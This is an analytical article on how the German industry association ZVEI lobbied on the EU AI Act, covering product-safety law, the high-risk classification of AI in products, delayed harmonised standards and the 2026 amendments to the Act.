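# ZVEI and the EU AI Act: the German electrical industry's lobbying on product safety, standards and simplification

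## ZVEI, industrial AI and EU product-safety law

ZVEI is the trade association of Germany's electrical and digital industry. Since 2021 it has lobbied on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Its main demand, which has changed little, is that AI built into industrial products should remain under the safety law that already covers those products. How reasonable that is depends largely on how EU product law works, which is older than the AI Act and served as its template.

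### The association

ZVEI's initials come from an older name, Zentralverband Elektrotechnik- und Elektronikindustrie, roughly "central association of the electrical engineering and electronics industry". By November 2023 it had become the Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Lobbyregister, 2023).

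The current entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), is more detailed, though ZVEI supplied all the figures. The association is based in Frankfurt am Main, with an office in Berlin for federal politics and a presence in Cologne, Brussels and Beijing. On 1 June 2026 it had 1,087 members, all companies or other organisations, ranging from large groups to small family firms. They work out common positions in some 400 committees. A year earlier, ZVEI (2025) put its membership at more than 1,100 and its staff at 170, and called the sector the second-largest in German industry.

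ZVEI says that sector employs about 900,000 people in Germany and had sales of around €225 billion in 2025. Braun (2026) gives a figure of 682,000 employees in *682.000 Leuten in der deutschen Elektro- und Digitalindustrie fehlen die Schlagzeilen*, an article for the trade magazine Elektronikpraxis. The two counts probably use different definitions of the sector. Even by the lower count, the industry employs almost as many people as German carmaking, but Braun complains that it gets far less political attention.

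ZVEI declared lobbying costs of between €5.66 million and €5.67 million for 2025, and the equivalent of 23.19 full-time lobbyists. For 2024, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) lists the same cost bracket and 25.14 full-time posts. Very little of this can be attributed to AI, because the money covers 103 legislative projects, many of them about electricity taxes, grid fees and wind power. The German sum is also a poor guide to what ZVEI spends on a law made in Brussels, because the German register concerns lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government. Work on the EU institutions belongs in the EU's Transparency Register, where ZVEI has a separate entry.

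At least two of the registered projects deal with the AI Act, and the second asks for much more than the first. ZVEI filed the first in June 2024, a few weeks before the Act entered into force. In Lobbyregister's *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des AI Acts* (2024), it asked for an "innovation-friendly" application of the Act in Germany, with clear definitions and little bureaucracy, and offered to support the work of the standards bodies. The second, from July 2025, seeks to change the law itself. In Lobbyregister's *Rahmenbedingungen für Industrial AI verbessern* (2025), ZVEI demands that products already subject to European product regulation be removed from the Act's scope entirely.

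ZVEI rarely lobbies alone. It belongs to the BDI, the umbrella federation of German industry, to DIN, the national standards body, and to Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries in Brussels. The BDI takes a similar line on AI in products. Its *Digital Fitness Check*, a set of recommendations to the European Commission, proposes moving the AI Act's high-risk requirements for many such products into the laws for each sector. Siemens, whose Peter Körte is one of ZVEI's three vice-presidents, has also campaigned on the Act in its own name. A demand made by several organisations may therefore start with the same few firms, which makes it hard to tell how much any one organisation contributed to a result.

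### What ZVEI means by industrial AI

In *From engineering excellence to smart manufacturing*, an essay for Orgalim, ZVEI's chief executive Wolfgang Weber (2026) defines industrial AI as AI applied in industrial environments "to automate, optimise and secure value creation". His examples are machines that learn from data to predict their own failures, tune production or catch defects.

Weber presents this as the next stage of Industrie 4.0, the label that German industry and government adopted in the early 2010s for networked, data-driven manufacturing. The policy paper *Industrie 4.0* describes the goal as using digital technology to make production more flexible, for instance by automating the manufacture of goods to individual specifications. That takes reliable data from many machines and often from many companies. The government has since made the same connection. In July 2026 the economics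 minister, Katherina Reiche, relaunched the official Industrie 4.0 platform with AI as a key priority. According to the website deutschland.de in *Reiche* (2026), the aim is for AI applications to be a standard part of industrial activity by 2030.

In *Seizing Opportunities, Unleashing Innovation* (2025), ZVEI sees Germany's advantage in two fields that it wants to combine: operational technology (the controllers, sensors and drives that run a plant) and information technology (the software and networks that process data). A language model trained on the internet has little information about how a particular press or turbine behaves over ten years, but the companies that build and run such equipment have the records. Siemens is relying on the same advantage, Forsdick (2026) reported for Fortune in *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*

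Each company holds only part of the data and has good reasons not to give it to competitors. ZVEI is therefore interested in shared industrial data spaces, which are common technical and contractual rules that let firms exchange data while each keeps control of its own. It supports Manufacturing-X, a German programme to build such spaces for manufacturers and their suppliers, and is a member of the Industrial Digital Twin Association, which develops a standard format for describing a machine or component digitally.

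In a survey by ZVEI, almost half of the companies reported productive use of industrial AI, and more than half planned to devote between 10 and 25 percent of their total investment to it. ZVEI's *Reforming EU Digital Regulation to Strengthen Germany as an Industrial Location* quotes an estimate by IW Consult that the market for industrial AI applications and services is worth up to €52 billion now and will reach about €380 billion by 2035. That is a sevenfold rise, or about 22 percent a year if the starting point is 2025. ZVEI does not say who commissioned the study or which region's market it measures. IW Consult is a subsidiary of the German Economic Institute (IW), which is close to employers and has ZVEI as a member, so it seems fair to treat the €380 billion as a forecast from within organised industry.

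In *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen* (2025), ZVEI argues that industrial AI differs fundamentally from AI in previously unregulated fields because factories have used AI methods under product law for decades. It says existing product-safety laws and the new Product Liability Directive already cover industrial AI in various areas, and calls a second law "double regulation".

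ZVEI is right that EU product-safety law applies to a machine whatever software is inside it. Its appeal to long experience with AI in factories is weaker, because some of that experience is with older and simpler methods, and rules written with those in mind may not be adequate for a system that learns its behaviour from data. The EU legislature disagreed with ZVEI. A recital of the AI Act gives machinery and medical devices as examples of products where AI may create risks that the sectoral law does not address.

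Industrial AI has become a Commission priority. In late November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that the blueprint covers six sectors, including advanced manufacturing and robotics, and lists simpler rules and better data sharing among the conditions for progress. The Commission has promised only to review the recommendations. Snabe's appointment had already drawn criticism because of close ties to Siemens, whose supervisory board Snabe has chaired. According to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*, the Commission said it had assessed the conflict of interest but did not publish its findings.

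On 30 November, Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital economy, welcomed what it called the EU's draft strategy for industrial AI and asked for concrete implementation. ZVEI does not appear to have responded by early December. Its reaction to the Commission's 2025 Apply AI strategy suggests what a response might contain. In ZVEI's *The EU's Apply AI Strategy Must Address the Issue of Double Regulation*, managing director Sarah Bäumchen praised the strategy's emphasis on industry and called for changes to the existing rules.

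### How the New Legislative Framework works

The product law that ZVEI wants to preserve follows a common model, the New Legislative Framework (NLF). The EU adopted it in 2008, building on an approach from the 1980s. Separate laws cover products such as lifts, toys, radio equipment and medical devices, but they share the same basic procedure.

The legislature first sets essential requirements, which state in fairly general terms what a product must achieve. For example, a lift must not be able to start while its doors are open. The legislature leaves the engineering to others. The manufacturer has to identify the product's risks, design against them and document the result.

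Harmonised standards supply the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies (CEN and CENELEC for most industrial products) to write specifications that turn the general requirements into design rules and test methods. Experts from companies do much of this work, often through national bodies such as DIN. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses another solution has to prove on its own that the solution is good enough, which is slower and legally riskier. When standards are late, a persistent problem with the AI Act, manufacturers have to take this slower and riskier route.

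Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. The framework provides several assessment procedures, called modules. Under Module A, internal production control, the manufacturer itself compiles the technical documentation, makes sure that production matches it and takes sole responsibility. For riskier products, the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Depending on the module, the notified body examines a specimen of the product, tests individual units or audits the manufacturer's quality system. Under some laws, a manufacturer may assess its own product only if it has applied the harmonised standards in full; otherwise it must use a notified body.

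The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, although people often mistake it for an official seal of approval. Module A products can go on sale without anyone outside the company having examined them.

Market surveillance keeps manufacturers honest. National authorities can demand the documentation, take products off the shelf for testing, and order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall them. The system puts a lot of trust in manufacturers at the start and relies on checks afterwards, which is a large advantage for an industry with thousands of product types.

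### The AI Act's test for products

The AI Act uses the same system of standards, assessments, notified bodies and CE marks. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI, the category just short of a ban. AI systems can fall into this category through a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment or the management of critical infrastructure, or through Article 6(1), which applies to AI in products. The second route matters most to ZVEI.

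Article 6(1) has two conditions, and an AI system must meet both:

1. The system is intended as a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU laws in Annex I of the Act.
2. That law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on the market.

An AI system that stops a lift from moving when someone is in the doorway is high-risk, because it performs a safety function and EU law requires a notified body for lifts. Software that only forecasts when the lift's motor will need servicing would normally fail the first condition, provided that a wrong forecast endangers nobody. The meaning of "safety component" is contested, however, because the AI Act and the new Machinery Regulation define it differently. The second condition relies on judgments that legislators had already made about each type of product, so AI does not become high-risk by this route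 where the sectoral law always allows self-assessment.

Many products made by ZVEI's members do not meet the first condition for high-risk classification, because the Low Voltage Directive, which covers much ordinary mains-powered equipment, is not listed in Annex I. A connected appliance can still meet it, because the Radio Equipment Directive is listed.

Annex I has two sections, which the 2024 text treated very differently. Section A listed twelve NLF laws, including those on machinery, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. The Act's requirements applied directly to high-risk AI in these products. The provider had to run a risk management system, control the quality of its training data, keep logs, enable human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements were checked as part of the conformity assessment under the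 sectoral law, so no second assessment was needed, and the provider could keep a single set of technical documentation. Some sectoral laws let manufacturers avoid using a notified body if they applied harmonised standards. Under the Act, manufacturers could keep that option only if they also applied harmonised standards, or Commission common specifications where these existed, covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Without such standards or specifications, they could no longer self-assess high-risk AI under those laws.

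Section B contained eight laws on cars, tractors, aircraft, railways, ships' equipment and similar products. Most of these rest on type approval, in which an authority approves a model against detailed technical rules, and they fall outside the NLF. The Act applied its high-risk requirements to these products only indirectly, by amending the sectoral laws so that the Commission must take the requirements into account when it next writes detailed rules under them. Until the Commission does so, a carmaker has no new high-risk duties under the AI Act for the safety components of its cars.

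By "double regulation", ZVEI means that Section A products face two sets of requirements, though mostly within one procedure. The BDI's proposal would treat Section A products much like Section B products. ZVEI's registered demand, read literally, goes further, because a product outside the Act's scope would also be exempt from duties unrelated to the high-risk category. The AI omnibus, the amending law that the EU published on 24 July 2026, applied the Section B approach only to machinery.

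## ZVEI's response to the AI Act proposal, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In August, ZVEI (2021) replied with ten pages of comments, often proposing replacement wording. It did not oppose the law, and it welcomed the plan to reserve the strictest rules for high-risk systems. It also supported the link to the NLF, which its members knew well.

Even so, the comments contain the warning about "double regulation" that ZVEI has repeated since. The Commission had proposed many duties with no equivalent in the NLF, and ZVEI wanted a specific justification for them. At this stage it asked legislators only to examine how far a general AI law was preferable to amending the law for each sector, not to take industrial products out of the Act.

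### The amendments of August 2021

ZVEI's most basic objection was to the definition of AI. The Commission had defined it as software developed with any technique listed in an annex, which covered statistical methods and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as well as machine learning. ZVEI pointed out that this would include programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run much automated machinery. An engineer writes the controller's rules, such as stopping a conveyor when someone opens the guard, and the controller follows them without learning anything. Software that optimises hospital appointments would also have counted as AI. The objection was sound, because some of the Act's main requirements, such as those on training data, make little sense for a device with fixed rules.

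ZVEI also considered the definition of a safety component too broad. The Commission included any part that fulfils a safety function and any part whose failure endangers people or property. ZVEI wanted to cover only parts that fulfil a safety function and also endanger people if they fail. It proposed deleting "property", which the Machinery Directive's definition did not mention, arguing that AI for simple quality control or predictive maintenance would otherwise become high-risk. This claim was somewhat overstated, since the AI would also have to be in a product that needs third-party assessment. ZVEI's wording would also have excluded AI that steers a robot arm if the manufacturer gave it no safety function, even though its failure can injure someone.

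ZVEI wanted to remove users, meaning the organisations that operate AI systems, from the proposal's scope. The proposal was based on the EU's power to harmonise the single market, and ZVEI thought a law on selling products should not regulate their use, which contracts and product liability law could cover. However, some risks arise only in use. Even if a manufacturer builds in a way to override a system, only the operator can assign a trained person to oversee it.

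The Commission had asked for data sets that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". ZVEI called this unrealistic and proposed deleting the last two conditions. It argued that industrial data is often incomplete, that the cost of cleaning it has to be weighed against the benefit, and that developers sometimes need test data with deliberate errors. ZVEI would have preferred to leave the details of data governance to standards.

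ZVEI also asked for the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers products with a wireless function, to be removed from the list of product laws. It argued that the directive requires third-party assessment only for matters such as the use of radio spectrum, not for safety. The objection is fair, since an AI safety component could become high-risk only because the appliance containing it has a radio.

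ZVEI also wanted to limit the Commission's own powers. It called for the deletion of Article 41, which allowed the Commission to adopt common specifications, technical rules that it sets itself in place of harmonised standards. ZVEI argued that such rules would create a parallel system and that not all stakeholders take part in drafting them. It also had an interest in keeping to harmonised standards, because company experts would have less say over a Commission text. ZVEI objected, too, to the wide use of delegated acts, by which the Commission can change parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The proposal allowed this for the techniques that defined AI and the list of high-risk uses, among other things. ZVEI wanted such changes only after consultation with stakeholders.

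ZVEI also proposed some much smaller amendments. It wanted the mandatory risk management to cover only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, since "risk" could otherwise include financial losses or late projects. It also wanted a change to an AI system to count as a "substantial modification", which triggers a new conformity assessment, only if the provider had not foreseen the change.

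### The trilogue paper of June 2023

The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to a European Sources Online timeline. On the day of Parliament's vote, ZVEI published a short paper for the trilogue, the negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission on a final text.

The most important new demand in ZVEI's *AI-Act* was for a causal link between the two conditions of Article 6(1), that the AI is a safety component and that the product needs third-party assessment. To be high-risk under that article, the AI would have to directly affect the safety-relevant elements that make the assessment necessary. Suppose a machine needs a notified body because it could crush an operator's hand, and it also contains an AI system that detects overheating. Under the Commission's test, the AI system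 is high-risk if it counts as a safety component. Under ZVEI's, it is not high-risk, because the machine needs a notified body for a different hazard.

The Commission treated a third-party assessment requirement as a rough sign that a product is dangerous enough for its AI safety components to need strict rules, while ZVEI treated it as a judgment about one particular hazard. ZVEI's reading is more precise, but the failure of an overheating monitor can still cause a fire, and manufacturers would have had to establish for each product which hazard had led legislators to require a notified body.

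ZVEI supported its case with estimates of how many systems the high-risk rules would cover. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications. A March 2023 study by the Initiative for Applied Artificial Intelligence classified 18 percent of the applications it examined as high-risk and found the status of another 40 percent unclear. The 40 percent figure is more worrying, because a company that cannot tell whether the rules apply has to pay for legal advice even if they do not. Neither the Commission's estimate nor the study's was specific to AI in industrial products.

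In the paper, ZVEI also hardened its position on the definition of AI. It now wanted the definition to focus on machine learning, especially systems that continue to learn in operation and act autonomously, and complained that neither the Council's nor Parliament's text mentioned continued learning. It is unclear whether ZVEI meant continued learning to be a strict requirement. If so, the definition would exclude a camera system that a developer trains to recognise people near a robot and then freezes, even though the system's behaviour comes entirely from data.

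Finally, ZVEI asked for a transition period of at least 36 months. Parliament and the Commission wanted 24, and the Council 36. ZVEI argued that companies needed time to build the requirements into new designs, and that they also depended on standards bodies to finish their work, the Commission to publish guidelines, and national authorities to accredit testing bodies and hire people who understood AI. A delay in any of these could hold up the rest. The standards were later delayed, which showed that this concern was justified.

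### Language models and the firms that adapt them

Parliament had just added rules for foundation models, the large, general-purpose models behind tools like ChatGPT. ZVEI asked for requirements "as low as possible" and only as extensive as necessary, but did not say which ones it would accept. It saw the late addition as proof that rules should be technology-neutral, because legislators would otherwise have to keep amending the law.

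Others made more specific proposals. According to the German AI Association (2023), the governments of Germany, France and Italy advocated "mandatory self-regulation" for developers of foundation models in November, while Parliament wanted obligations for all such developers.

The final Act calls these models general-purpose AI models and imposes binding duties on their providers. Providers must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties. Codes of practice help providers show that they comply, which leaves some room for self-regulation, but ZVEI's request was too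 general to tell whether this met it.

In its June 2025 paper *Verschlankung des AI Acts*, ZVEI warned that companies that integrate a language model into their products or work processes might unexpectedly count as its provider. They would then have duties that are hard to fulfil without inside knowledge of the model. ZVEI asked the Commission to keep the original developers responsible for compliance and to interpret the rules on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose) in a workable way.

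The demand is reasonable for light adaptation, because a machine builder that trains a model on its service manuals knows little about how the developer made it. The case is weaker for extensive retraining, which can change a model's behaviour in ways the original developer cannot test. The demand concerned only the duties for models. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one becomes that system's provider.

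### The demands compared with the 2024 text

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The table compares ZVEI's main demands with the final text from the Council of the European Union, as it stood before the AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended it.

| ZVEI's demand | Final 2024 text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude statistical and logic-based software from the definition of AI | Article 3(1) requires a system to "infer" how to generate outputs; some logic-based methods remain | Partly adopted |
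| Narrow the definition of safety component and delete "property" | Article 3(14) keeps "property" and the broad definition | Rejected |
| Exempt foreseen changes from "substantial modification" | Article 3(23) exempts changes planned in the initial conformity assessment | Adopted |
| Remove users from the scope | Article 26 gives "deployers", the new name for users, a list of duties | Rejected |
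| Limit risk management to health, safety and fundamental rights | Article 9(2) names these risks | Adopted |
| Drop the demand for error-free and complete data | Article 10(3) keeps it, but only "to the best extent possible" | Partly adopted |
| Remove the Radio Equipment Directive from the product list | The directive is in Annex I, Section A | Rejected |
| Tie high-risk status to the reason for third-party assessment | Article 6(1) contains no such link | Rejected |
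| Delete common specifications | Article 41 keeps them as a fallback | Partly adopted |
| Tighten the limits on delegated acts | The power to change the definition of AI is gone; most others remain | Partly adopted |
| Allow at least 36 months for transition | Article 113 allows 36 months for AI in products and 24 for most other rules | Adopted for products |

ZVEI had more success in changing the Act's duties than in changing who has to fulfil them. All four of its rejected demands would have reduced the number of products or organisations subject to the Act's rules. Most of its successful demands made the rules easier to follow for those already covered. This helps to explain why ZVEI continued to campaign after 2024 and turned to the Act's scope.

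The definition of AI is the main exception. A recital in the Council of the European Union's text excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", which should keep out an ordinary programmable logic controller. But the same recital includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches that "infer from encoded knowledge", and under Article 3(1) a system "may" adapt after deployment, so continued learning is not a condition. By 2025 the dispute had moved from controllers to optimisation software, a less clear case. ZVEI was still dissatisfied after the Commission published guidelines on the definition, arguing that "inference" could also describe mathematical optimisation, which the definition was supposed to leave out, and that nobody had settled what "basic data processing" meant.

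The legislators kept the Commission's power to adopt common specifications but set conditions. The Commission can act only if it has already requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. There must also be no prospect of a suitable standard within a reasonable time. Once a harmonised standard is available, the Commission must repeal the specifications that the standard replaces. In 2023 ZVEI had opposed making common specifications compulsory, and it largely succeeded, because a provider may choose another solution if it justifies that the solution is at least equivalent.

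The changes to delegated acts were more modest. The final text dropped the annex of AI techniques and the Commission's power to amend it, but added new powers over general-purpose models. Parliament or the Council can revoke the delegated powers and block individual acts, and the Commission must consult experts from the member states. ZVEI had wanted a matching obligation to consult industry, but the final text does not include one.

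ZVEI also failed to get a clear division of responsibility between companies in a supply chain. In 2021 it had asked that the supplier of an AI system remain responsible for it when another company builds it into a product, because the manufacturer cannot document software whose details the supplier keeps secret. Under Article 25, a manufacturer that sells a high-risk safety component with its product under its own name becomes the provider. The supplier must agree in writing to give the manufacturer the necessary information and technical access, but the manufacturer remains liable for compliance.

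The transition period was ZVEI's clearest success. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from KAN, a German occupational safety and standards body, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. The rules for high-risk AI in products were due to apply a year later, until the omnibus changed the timetable.

None of this shows that ZVEI caused the changes. The Council had already supported a 36-month period before ZVEI published its trilogue paper. The recital on the definition of AI refers to alignment with international organisations, and the Commission had drawn on the OECD's definition in 2021. Any machine learning developer could have made ZVEI's complaint about error-free data.

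In 2023, twelve European industry associations called for similar changes in a joint statement on preserving NLF principles in the AI Act. ZVEI did not sign it, but its European federation Orgalim did, along with associations for home appliances, machine tools and medical technology. The signatories wanted high-risk status only where safety criteria in the sectoral law require third-party assessment. This was close to ZVEI's own proposal, and neither was adopted. ZVEI wanted the provision on common specifications deleted, while the signatories asked to keep them as a temporary fallback under strict conditions. The final Article 41 is closer to the signatories' request.

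In July 2023, the German AI Association (2023) asked for proportionate rules on foundation models and changes to the definitions and the high-risk category. In September, the BDI warned against overregulation in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), its paper for the trilogue. Because so many organisations asked for much the same things, only drafts and records of the negotiations could show whose wording the legislators used.

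## Late standards, overlapping laws and German supervision

In the 2024 text, legislators gave manufacturers of AI products 36 months to comply, assuming that harmonised standards would exist well before the period ended. The standards were late, and from 2025 much of ZVEI's lobbying was about deadlines.

### Why missing standards matter

When standards are late, a manufacturer can lose the right to assess its own product under Module A, because for some products that right depends on standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. For example, a company that makes a wireless gas detector with a high-risk AI component could follow every radio standard and still need a notified body, because the standard on how AI systems keep logs is unfinished.

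In June 2025 ZVEI warned that the transition to the new rules would bring a sharp rise in requests to notified bodies, at short notice and hard to plan for. ZVEI's *Cut and simplify*, an English paper from the same month, adds that missing standards had already caused severe delays under the Radio Equipment Directive. Notified bodies cannot expand quickly because they need staff who understand AI and an authority must first authorise them for this work. In October, ZVEI's *Nationale Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* said that the scope, procedure and timing of accreditation in Germany were still open, and recalled similar trouble with the Medical Device Regulation.

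The problem is real, but it affects fewer products than ZVEI implies. A lift needs a notified body with or without AI standards, so late standards only make that body's job harder. Where the sectoral law always allows self-assessment, the AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The extra demand for notified bodies comes from products between these two cases, and ZVEI does not estimate how many there are.

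### JTC 21 and its timetable

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and they gave the work to JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. According to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, the original deadline was April 2025. The committee missed it, and in the second quarter of 2025 the Commission set a new deadline of August 2026, when most high-risk rules were due to apply. Even then, the committee expected to deliver its first standards only in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so companies would have received them just as the duties began, or later.

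In October 2025 the technical boards of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The bodies could skip the final vote if the public enquiry, the stage at which anyone may comment, had a positive result. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the boards had also put on hold new projects outside the Commission's request.

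These faster procedures have drawbacks. When the standards bodies skip the final vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next edition, so a standard could be published with faults that reviewers had already found. A small drafting group also gives outsiders less influence over the text, although the working groups still see each draft. Participation was already a sensitive issue, and the European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting.

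The first result came in July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of every provider of high-risk AI. The Commission reviews a standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal (European Commission, *General FAQ*). For EN 18286, the review took about three months from adoption, and the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

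EN 18286 does little for a manufacturer that hopes to avoid a notified body. The condition for self-assessment concerns the requirements for the AI system itself, and quality management is a separate duty of the provider. The standards that matter for self-assessment were still drafts in late 2026:

- **Risk management (prEN 18228).** The experts finished a draft in December 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The German public enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, as DIN (2026) lists it.
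- **Cybersecurity (prEN 18282).** The draft reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, more than eight months after its due date. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry, gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.
- **Logging (prEN 18229-1).** This draft also reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, but fifteen months late. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027.

Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development. The published total is a poor measure of readiness because it includes technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

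ZVEI's part in this work is hard to trace. ZVEI belongs to DIN, whose committees prepare the German position on each draft. DIN's entry for the risk management draft names the responsible German working group, "Foundational standards and conformity", but not the people or companies in it. In May 2024, ZVEI's *Aus Fehlern lernen* said that companies, especially medium-sized ones, could spare less and less for standards committees. It asked for a tax incentive modelled on the one for research, so that firms could claim staff and material costs. The request makes sense because so much of the Act depends on the standards, but it also means that industry is short of people for the standards work that it complains is late.

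### The demand for more time

In June 2025, ZVEI proposed that the deadlines run from the publication of the harmonised standards, and considered 24 months realistic for companies to apply them. If legislators refused, it wanted manufacturers to be allowed to use Module A until the standards were available.

ZVEI's second proposal, the fallback, would have removed the queue at the notified bodies, but it has a serious weakness. A manufacturer would have judged a new kind of safety component against general legal requirements, without an outside examiner or a standard to give it and the authorities an agreed measure of compliance. The manufacturer would still have been liable for the result, and authorities could still have checked the product after sale.

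Many others asked for a delay that year. In early July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause in an open letter to the Commission. ZVEI had made its own demand separately two weeks earlier. In the autumn, the *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, filed in the German lobby register, asked for the high-risk requirements to be postponed by at least 24 months because key standards were unlikely before December 2026. ZVEI wanted a deadline that would move with the standards, which is more complicated than a pause of fixed length.

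The Commission initially chose a moving deadline too. Its November 2025 proposal tied the high-risk rules to the availability of standards "or other support tools", according to a summary from the Austrian Parliament, with latest possible dates in case the standards were late again. The final law has only fixed dates. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028. This delays the Annex III rules by sixteen months and the product rules by a year. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the original date for Annex III systems.

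In a recital, EU legislators gave late standards and the member states' slow creation of supervisory and assessment structures as reasons for the amendment. ZVEI had complained about both, but the new dates do not give its members the 24 months they asked for after a standard appears. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027, manufacturers will have about fourteen months before the rules for products take effect, and less if they wait for the Commission to cite the standard. For Annex III systems, they will have only six months. If the drafts are delayed again, the dates will not change without another amendment.

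Even so, fixed dates have advantages. Under ZVEI's proposal, every month of delay in the standards committees, where company experts do much of the drafting, would have postponed the law by a month. A latest date would have limited the postponement, but ZVEI did not suggest one. A fixed date also lets companies, notified bodies and authorities plan their hiring and budgets.

The case against delay is stronger for AI systems that product-safety law does not cover, such as those that screen job applicants. Applicants rejected by such a system must wait until December 2027 for the Act's rules on data quality and human oversight. AI in a machine or a medical device remains subject to sectoral safety law in the meantime, so ZVEI's request for its own members is easier to defend than a general pause. Delay also penalises firms that prepared early. The requirements have been public since July 2024,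 and a manufacturer can start documenting its training data without a standard, though it may have to redo some of the work once the standard appears.

### The member survey

In June 2025, ZVEI published results from a survey of its member companies as evidence of the burden. 85 percent of companies said that the Act in its current form did not increase competitiveness, 65 percent did not yet know how they would implement the requirements, and 30 percent agreed that the Act increased legal certainty.

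The first figure is weaker than it looks because a company that expects no effect on competitiveness would give the same answer as one that expects serious harm. Few safety laws would get a favourable result on this question. The 30 percent figure has a similar problem, because ZVEI does not report how many companies disagreed and how many had no opinion. The 65 percent figure is the most useful because it fits the situation in mid-2025, when companies had neither the standards nor the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems. However, it may therefore reflect the delay more than the Act itself. ZVEI gives no sample size, response rate or survey dates, so none of the three results can be taken as the view of the whole industry.

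According to the same paper, the greatest obstacles to AI in the industry are unclear economic benefit, missing data or fear of data misuse, and a lack of skilled staff. Regulation is not among them, although ZVEI argues that heavy regulation in Germany makes failed AI projects more expensive.

ZVEI's €300,000 cost figure should also be read with caution, because ZVEI has used it for three different claims. In May 2024 it wrote that a firm with 50 employees would face average compliance costs of €300,000 for selling an AI product in its first year on the market. By June 2025 it was citing more than €300,000 for the conformity assessment of one product, and in October it put total compliance costs at up to €300,000 per high-risk system. The first is an average, the second a minimum for the expensive cases and the third an upper limit, yet all three appear to go back to the Commission's preparatory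 work of 2021.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

ZVEI treats the AI Act as part of a larger problem, in which several new digital laws apply to the same product. In September 2024, ZVEI's *Für einen funktionierenden digitalen Binnenmarkt* sorted the conflicts into "worst cases", where obeying one law could mean breaking another, and less severe "heavy cases". It classed the AI Act's overlap with the Machinery Regulation as a heavy case, while both worst cases involved other laws.

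One of them concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software with a data connection and applies in full from December 2027. Manufacturers must close security holes with updates. The EU's ecodesign rules, however, forbid updates that worsen a product's performance beyond set limits. A patch that slows a device or increases its power consumption could therefore comply with the Cyber Resilience Act but break the ecodesign rules. ZVEI wanted a modest and sensible fix, in which the detailed ecodesign rules would permit such losses when security requires them.

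ZVEI supports the Cyber Resilience Act in principle. In Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung des Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) mit einem horizontalen Ansatz* (2024), it endorsed a single law across all sectors as the reference point for product security. For AI, it instead wants the requirements placed in each sectoral law. The two positions are consistent if the aim is to have one law for each risk, whether that law is sectoral or covers all sectors. ZVEI also wants the Commission to withdraw the separate cybersecurity rules under the Radio Equipment Directive once the Cyber Resilience Act applies, which would fit that aim.

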